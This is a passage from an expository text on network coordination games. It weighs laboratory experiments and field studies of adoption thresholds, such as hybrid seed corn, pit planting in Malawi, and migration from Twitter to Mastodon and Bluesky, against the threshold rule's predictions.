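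Mistakes make a difference only when *P* is 1. Suppose persons 2 and 20, who prefer blue, choose red by mistake. Each now has three neighbours on red, so they stay on red. Persons 4 and 18 now also have three neighbours on red, so they switch too, followed by 6 and 16, until the whole ring is red. When *P* is 3, people give up their preferred colour only if all four neighbours use the other one, so persons 2 and 20 immediately return to blue.

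All three groups with *P* = 1 quickly agreed on one colour and kept it until the end. All three groups with *P* = 3 stayed divided for 150 rounds. Only the payoffs differed between the two versions, so the result is good evidence that the thresholds come from the payoffs. It also supports the theory of rare mistakes described earlier, because the *P* = 1 groups would have stayed divided without the 4 per cent of choices that were not best responses.

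The theory did worse in the second experiment. Mäs and Helbing linked each person only to people who preferred the other colour. If everyone starts with their preferred colour, the exact rule predicts the endless cycle described earlier, in which everyone switches at every step and nobody matches. With *P* = 1, the version with random mistakes predicts that the cycle lasts at least 150 rounds.

The participants quickly broke out of the cycle. All three groups with *P* = 1 agreed on one colour. So did all four groups with *P* = 3, much faster than the model with mistakes predicts, though one of them later split into blocks. A player following best response expects neighbours to repeat their last choice, but people who see their neighbours alternating soon stop expecting this. We should therefore not expect the rule's endless cycles in human groups.

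### What mistakes depend on

Bergin and Lipman's objection, described earlier, raises the question of whether people err less when a mistake would lose them more or when they are already doing well. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, tested this in a large population with two groups that had different preferences. Best response again described people's choices well. The chance of a mistake depended on what the best response would earn but not on what the mistake would earn, which better fits the idea that people err less when they are already doing well. Mistakes also depended on a person's group and became rarer over time.

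The results of Mäs and Nax do not settle the matter, because the payoffs from the two colours, *m* + *P* and 4 − *m*, always add up to 4 + *P*. For a given bonus, the more a person would lose by a mistake, the more their best response earns. Only the comparison between the two bonuses can separate the explanations.

Some mistakes may come from misjudging the payoffs. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, studied coordination games without a network and attributed nearly half of the variation in behaviour to imprecise perception. People coordinated more often when the payoffs came from a narrow range. A threshold measured in one experiment may therefore shift if people have recently played games with quite different payoffs.

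### Groups paid only if everyone agrees

Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, asked what happens when people prefer different outcomes but all need to agree. In each of 81 games, 36 students had one minute to agree on red or blue. They had about 5.6 neighbours on average, saw only those neighbours' colours, and could change their own at any time. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 agreed. If they did, a student might earn $1.25 for blue and $0.75 for red, or the reverse. In some games the amounts were $1.50 and $0.50.

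This game differs from the coordination game of the earlier sections because matching a neighbour earns nothing in itself. Unless the other 35 people all choose the same colour, red and blue both earn zero, so there is no unique best response. Neighbours' choices matter only as evidence of what the rest of the group is doing.

Even so, simulations reproduced part of the pattern with a simple rule, in which a person chooses each colour with probability proportional to its payoff multiplied by the share of neighbours using it. This is a probabilistic version of the threshold rule, since a person is equally likely to choose either colour when the share of neighbours using blue is exactly *q*. For someone whose payoff is $1.25 for blue and $0.75 for the other colour, *q* is 0.375. Simulated groups following this rule tended to take longer in the games that took people longer, with a correlation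 of 0.60.

The students reached agreement in 55 of the 81 games. In 27 games, the 6, 9 or 14 people with the most neighbours preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other. The students agreed in 24 of these games, always on the well-connected minority's colour. In the other 54 games, two groups of 18 had opposite preferences. They agreed in 14 of the 18 games where most links ran between the groups, but in only 17 of the 36 where links ran mainly within the groups or were balanced. This fits the cluster theorem, since groups with few outside links can more easily keep to their own choice.

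People who stayed with their preferred colour when most neighbours used the other earned more on average, but nobody held out every time. The person who earned most accepted the less profitable colour in 27 of the 55 successful games.

### Spreading from neighbour to neighbour

In the experiments described so far, everyone had a choice from the start. *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) studied how a behaviour spreads from a few people, which bears on the dispute about long links. About 1,500 people, according to The Journalist's Resource, joined online health communities in which the experimenter had decided who was linked to whom. In some communities a person's neighbours were also linked to one another, while in others the links were random. People heard about a health forum only through messages from their contacts, and the experimenter recorded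 who registered.

HealthDay reports that 54 per cent of people in the clustered communities registered for the forum, against 38 per cent in the random ones, and that the behaviour spread four times as fast. If each message had persuaded people independently of the others, the forum should have spread better in the random networks, because fewer messages would have gone to people who had already heard of it. The messages therefore seem to have reinforced one another.

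It is less clear whether this is a threshold in the game's sense. Nobody paid the participants to match their neighbours, and registering gave them no benefit that depended on their neighbours in a known way. Some people also registered after one message, which the strict version of Centola and Macy's model rules out. The figures for return visits fit the game a little better, because they show who kept using the forum. Of those with one friend in the forum, 15 per cent came back, compared with more than 30 per cent of those with two and more than 40 per cent of those with three.

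### Committed minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues measured how many people it takes to overturn a convention. They used ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, members met in random pairs and each proposed a name for a picture, earning a reward if the names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, a few members working for the experimenters began to insist on another. The rest switched when these committed members made up about a quarter of the group, and kept the old name when there were fewer of them.

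This result is consistent with the threshold rule. The two names are equally good, so the threshold is one half, and a committed quarter would convert nobody if everyone could see the whole group. But people in this experiment met one partner at a time and could only estimate what the group was doing from recent meetings. Suppose each person follows the majority of their last 12 partners and tosses a coin if there is a tie. With a committed minority of 25 per cent, about 3 per cent of the others will choose the new name by chance. That raises its share, which leads more people to see a majority for it. For a large group, we calculate that this process converts everyone if the minority is above about 24 per cent, and stops almost at once if it is below. With a longer memory, the critical share moves closer to one half. It would therefore probably not be a quarter in settings where people remember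 more, or where one of the two behaviours has a higher payoff.

People may also change conventions by passing through a neutral position. In *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality*, groups voted repeatedly between two options. Voting had a small cost, and those in the majority received one and a half times that cost. Participants could also abstain, which cost and earned nothing. Voting is therefore worthwhile only for someone who thinks their option is more than two-thirds likely to win. Each participant saw a small and partly falsified sample of the previous votes. Groups moved from one agreement to the other through periods in which many people abstained, and agreements were much shorter-lived when people could not abstain. The samples came from the whole group rather than from fixed neighbours, so clusters could not form.

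People can respond to majorities for reasons other than payoffs. *The marginal majority effect* reanalyses experiments in which people saw how popular two options were with earlier participants or, in one experiment, only which option was more popular. For most questions, people's choices shifted noticeably depending on which option was ahead, even when the lead was very small. This shift is a jump at one half, as in majority rule, but changing the payoffs would not move it.

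### Known payoffs and assigned neighbours

The best evidence for the threshold rule comes from experiments designed to make it easy to follow. People knew exactly what each choice would earn and how many of their neighbours had made it, but had little other information. They lacked what people in ordinary life use to look ahead, such as who their neighbours' neighbours are and what those people want. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2025), people had to work out the correct action from noisy local information. Small pockets kept choosing the wrong one, particularly in larger networks with fewer local links, even though everyone shared the same goal.

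Experimenters also assigned people to their positions in the network. Outside the laboratory, people choose many of their friends, often because they already behave alike, and can drop links that no longer suit them. Their payoffs are also usually unknown, since nobody can say how much someone gains from using the same messaging service as a particular colleague.

The theory is chiefly about a population that already uses B, but in most of these experiments neither behaviour was established, and between 50 and 85 per cent of people chose the better one in the first round. The committed-minority groups are the main exception, but their convention was only minutes old. People who have used B for years have skills, equipment and expectations that depend on it, and an hour-long game does not measure how much these add to their threshold.

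## Field evidence: adoption observed outside the laboratory

In the 1930s, Iowa farmers faced a choice between a new behaviour, planting hybrid seed corn, and one they had followed for most of their lives. Laboratory games leave out this kind of choice. For *The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (1943), the sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross asked farmers when they had first heard of the seed and when they had first planted it. Most had known about it for years before they used it. Farmers usually first heard about it from salesmen, but neighbours who had grown it were more persuasive.

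A threshold rule predicts this delay, because hearing about the seed does not change what the neighbours plant. But a farmer who only wants to know whether the seed works would also wait to see a few harvests on nearby farms. The dates of hearing and planting cannot separate the two explanations.

The payoffs make learning a more plausible explanation than coordination for farmers' adoption of a new seed. A farmer's yield hardly depends on what the next farm plants, so the farmer gains little by matching it. A farmer can also try the seed on one field and see the result. By contrast, someone who tries a messaging service that none of their friends use learns little about how valuable it would be if those friends joined.

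### Two trained farmers in each village

*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in 200 villages in Malawi. Government advisers trained two farmers in each village to use pit planting, a technique of sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. The trial varied only how those two farmers were chosen. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had used pit planting in the previous year, although it raised the yields of the trained farmers who took it up by about 44 per cent.

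The researchers asked villagers with whom they discussed farming. They then simulated the spread of the technique from every possible pair of farmers, assuming either that one informed contact is enough or that a person needs two. If one is enough, the best pair is a well-connected farmer and another in a distant part of the network. If a person needs two, the best pair is two well-connected farmers who share many contacts. A third method also assumed that people need two informed contacts, but used the distance between houses instead of the network. In the remaining villages the advisers chose as usual. Each method covered 50 villages.

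| How the two farmers were chosen | Their average number of contacts | Villages where somebody else adopted, year 2 / year 3 | Other farmers using pits, year 2 / year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the adviser | 13 and 10 | 42% / 54% | 3.8% / 7.5% |
| Best pair if one contact is enough | 17 and 7 | 58% / 73% | 7.4% / 8.1% |
| Best pair if two are needed | 17 and 13 | 67% / 85% | 7.4% / 11.1% |
| Two needed, using distance | 9 and 6 | 53% / 73% | 7.6% / 8.8% |

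The third-year data cover only 141 villages. Choosing two well-connected farmers clearly did better than the advisers' choice at getting the technique started. The difference between the "one contact" and "two contacts" villages is less certain, because gaps this large could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.24 for the share of villages with another adopter in year 3, and 0.17 for the share of farmers).

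Other comparisons give more support to a threshold of two. If one contact were always enough, the simulations predict that at least 85 per cent of villages would have had another adopter by the second year, whoever the advisers trained. If two were needed, the predicted share is 70 per cent with the best pair and under half with the other pairs. The actual figures, 67 per cent with the best pair and 42 per cent with the advisers' choice, are much closer to the second prediction. However, a technique that passes from one contact only some of the time would also fail to spread in many villages. Beaman and colleagues reply that farmers talked about pit planting often enough that it could have spread from single contacts.

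They also compared individual farmers. Knowing two trained farmers could simply mean that a person is sociable, so they compared people in similar positions whose contacts had or had not been trained because of the random assignment. After a year, farmers who knew two trained farmers were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than those who knew none, while those who knew only one were 0.2 points more likely. In the second year, knowing two trained farmers raised adoption by 3.9 points, and knowing one raised it by 1.2. The gap in knowledge is statistically significant, but the gap in adoption is not (*p* = 0.16) and had nearly disappeared by the third year.

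The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that people often need two contacts to learn about a technique, and weaker evidence that they need two to adopt it. It does not support the coordination game in particular. Beaman and colleagues derive their threshold from a model in which a farmer takes the time to learn about a technique only if enough contacts know about it for their combined evidence to change the farmer's decision. This threshold counts informed contacts, whether or not they have adopted, and only 30 per cent of the trained farmers used the technique themselves in the first year.

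### Counting friends who have adopted

Online platforms record who adopted what, and when, for millions of people. In March 2013 about 3 million Facebook users changed their profile picture to an equals sign to support same-sex marriage. State and Adamic (2015), in *The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement*, found that each additional friend who changed was more likely than the last to prompt a person to do the same, up to about the eighth friend, after which the effect declined. The median woman who changed her picture did so after eight friends had, and the median man after ten. By comparison, people passed on three popular photo rumours after an average of only 1.3 to 1.5 friends had.

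The decline after the eighth friend is compatible with a threshold rule, because most people who have seen many friends change their picture and still keep their old one would never change. State and Adamic could reproduce the rise and fall in a simulation only if additional friends increased the pressure and people differed in how easily they were persuaded.

People plausibly want to match their friends here, since displaying a contested opinion is safer when others display it too. But people can also learn from their friends' pictures how common the opinion is, so these data support some kind of threshold rule without showing that it comes from a coordination game.

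The medians of eight and ten also overstate the thresholds. Suppose three people are all friends with one another. The first adopts unprompted, and each of the others needs to see one friend adopt. The last to adopt has two friends who already have, and so appears to need two. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion*, simulated larger networks in which everyone had the same threshold, 20 per cent of their neighbours. When they recorded the share of adopting neighbours at the moment of adoption, as most studies do, the recorded shares ranged widely above 20 per cent. About a tenth of the simulated people appeared to need every neighbour to adopt first.

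Better data can reduce this error. If a platform records that a person saw three adopters and did nothing, then saw four and adopted, the threshold must be four. If the person saw three and then nine, it could be anything from four to nine. Berry and colleagues suggest using the people whose thresholds are known exactly to estimate how thresholds vary with characteristics such as age, and then predicting everyone else's. In their simulations, the typical error fell from three to eight times the unavoidable minimum to less than 1.4 times. However, exact thresholds become rare when people have many neighbours. With an average of 12 neighbours, about 113 of 721 adopters had thresholds that could be measured exactly, and with 20 neighbours, only 13 of 983 did.

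They also examined 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users. The threshold was uncertain for about a fifth of adoptions. For two in five hashtags, whether reinforcement from several friends seemed to help depended on how researchers handled the uncertain cases.

### Separate groups of friends

In *Structural diversity in social contagion*, Ugander, Backstrom and colleagues (2012) asked whether the number of friends who have adopted is the right predictor of adoption. They studied 54 million e-mails inviting people to join Facebook. Each e-mail named the sender and other members who had the recipient's address. The chance of joining depended on how many separate groups these members formed, where a group is a set of members connected by friendships on the site. People were more likely to join when the e-mail named two members who were not friends with each other than when it named two who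 were. When the number of groups was the same, people with more contacts named in the e-mail were generally less likely to join.

This result does not fit the basic game, in which each neighbour on Facebook adds the same payoff whether or not they know the others. To fit it, the game would need to let a second friend from the same group add less than the first. Learning could also explain the result, since recommendations from a school friend and a colleague are more independent than two from the same office. People with contacts in several groups may also be more inclined to join. In addition, Facebook could see only contacts who had uploaded the person's address.

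The finding can be reconciled with Centola's online experiment, in which a behaviour spread further when people's neighbours knew one another. Clustering in that experiment affected how many messages people received, whereas Ugander and colleagues compared people with the same number of contacts.

Their data on continued use fit the game better. They followed about 10 million new users who had exactly 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 friends after a week. Three months later, users with no close-knit group among their friends were much less likely than the others to be visiting nearly every day, and users with several such groups were the most likely. This may be because a site is worth returning to if your friends are on it, but it may also be because sociable people both have more groups of friends and use the site more.

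### Influence or similarity

Friends tend to be alike, so they may adopt the same thing for the same reasons without influencing one another. In the equals-sign campaign, for example, 32.5 per cent of people who followed the Facebook page of the organisation that launched it changed their picture, against 1.6 per cent of others. Those who described themselves as very liberal were about 15 times as likely to change as conservatives. Since people with similar politics befriend each other, someone with ten adopting friends might have changed their picture anyway. State and Adamic acknowledge that their data cannot fully separate influence from similarity.

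In *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025) followed 276,431 academics on Twitter, now called X, 18 per cent of whom opened an account on its rival Bluesky by December 2024. To separate influence from similarity, they matched each person who had a contact move to Bluesky with similar people who did not, using 225 characteristics. A contact's move more than doubled a person's chance of joining the next day, and the effect faded within a week. But similarity accounted for 62 per cent of the apparent effect of one contact moving, and for up to 93 per cent when three or more moved. Without the matching, adoption would therefore have seemed to depend much more on having several contacts move than it did.

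Matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded, so Quelle and colleagues also used an outside event. On 30 August 2024 Brazil blocked X by court order. About 7 per cent of the Brazilian academics in the sample joined Bluesky within 30 days, against 0.37 per cent of the whole sample. Academics elsewhere who followed four or more Brazilians became over 7 per cent more likely to join than those who followed none. The ban was unrelated to the tastes of academics outside Brazil, so it gives better evidence of influence. It doesn't isolate their motive, because the ban both changed the payoffs from the two platforms, by taking Brazilians off X and prompting some to join Bluesky, and made Bluesky better known.

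### Leaving a platform without leaving it

Social platforms are among the best places to look for the coordination game, because people use them to reach one another. Yet Quelle and colleagues classified only 3.6 per cent of moves to Bluesky as needing reinforcement from several contacts. They attributed 63.6 per cent to single contacts, each with an independent chance of persuading someone, and most of the rest to outside events such as the 2024 US election. They classified the moves with a program trained on simulated cascades, so the accuracy of these figures depends on how closely the simulations resemble real cascades.

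The result is consistent with the coordination game, because joining Bluesky did not require anyone to leave X. In this version of the game, people can adopt both behaviours, and doing so takes very little effort. One contact on Bluesky can therefore be enough to make a person join, and people should keep X while enough of their contacts can be reached only there. By early 2025, 18.6 per cent of those who joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5 per cent of those who had not joined. Learning explains the single-contact pattern equally well, since seeing a contact join also suggests that Bluesky is worth trying.

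The earlier move from Twitter to Mastodon, after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, looks similar. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) found that on average only 6 per cent of the accounts a mover followed also moved, and about 46 per cent of those had moved before the mover did. This implies that a typical mover joined when roughly 3 per cent of the people they followed had. If people had to choose one platform, a threshold of 3 per cent would mean that Mastodon was worth over 30 times as much as Twitter per contact. But only 2.26 per cent of the movers deleted their Twitter accounts, and the group as a whole went on posting on both. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) attributes the incomplete move to technical barriers and to the contacts and reputation that people had built up on Twitter. That fits the game, in which leaving B lowers a player's payoff while many neighbours still use it.

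Mastodon consists of many separately run servers, and about 4 per cent of the people who moved to it later changed server. On average, 47 per cent of their contacts who had moved to Mastodon joined the new server at some point, against 11 per cent for the old one. About three quarters of the contacts who joined the new server did so before the person who switched. This looks more like people copying a large share of their contacts. But people on different servers can still follow one another, so the benefit of matching is small. Many of the new servers also served a particular profession or interest, so historians, for example, may join a server for historians without copying anyone.

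La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2023), in *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon*, found that the move spread faster in communities with fewer connections among their members. This finding does not by itself support the cluster theorem, which concerns the share of each person's links that stay inside a group. That share can be high even if the group has few links. The timing of the moves fitted an epidemic model, so the study does not specifically support a threshold rule or the coordination game.

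### Measuring the payoffs

Adoption records cannot test the coordination game's claim about payoffs. To examine it directly, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, asked 19,923 US users of four platforms how much money they would need to give up a platform for a month. The researchers carried out the choices of some randomly selected participants for real payment, which gave everyone a reason to answer truthfully. Participants also ranked particular connections by value.

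Facebook was worth $101 a month to the average user and X $78. Aral and colleagues estimate that a user's own connections account for 23.7 per cent of Facebook's value and 8.1 per cent of X's, or about $24 and $6 a month. Users do benefit from having their contacts on a platform, as the game assumes, but most of the value comes from elsewhere. In the model of Arditti and colleagues, the rest would count as an outside influence. Connections made up a smaller share of the value of X than of the other three platforms, so the moves from X to Mastodon and Bluesky are unlikely to show strong coordination.

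On Facebook and Instagram, people valued close contacts more than distant ones, which supports giving links different weights. They also valued a contact more if they were connected on another platform. In the game where people can adopt both behaviours, a second shared platform adds nothing, because two people use the better one. However, close friends are likely to be connected on several platforms, so the extra value may only reflect how close they are.

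The most direct evidence that people use a platform because others do comes from experiments with US college students on TikTok and Instagram. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that the platforms benefit users by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, but that the total became negative once they included the harm a platform does to people who don't use it. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes students who feel pressure to use a platform they would prefer did not exist.

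This is the strongest support here for the coordination game in particular, because neither similarity nor learning about a product's quality explains why people would keep using something they wish nobody had. Each student may do best by staying while the others stay, although many would be better off if everyone left. However, the experiments concern the value of using or giving up a platform, and do not measure what share of a student's friends would have to leave before the student did. None of these field studies varied the payoffs from two behaviours and checked whether people's thresholds moved as *b*/(*a* + *b*) predicts.
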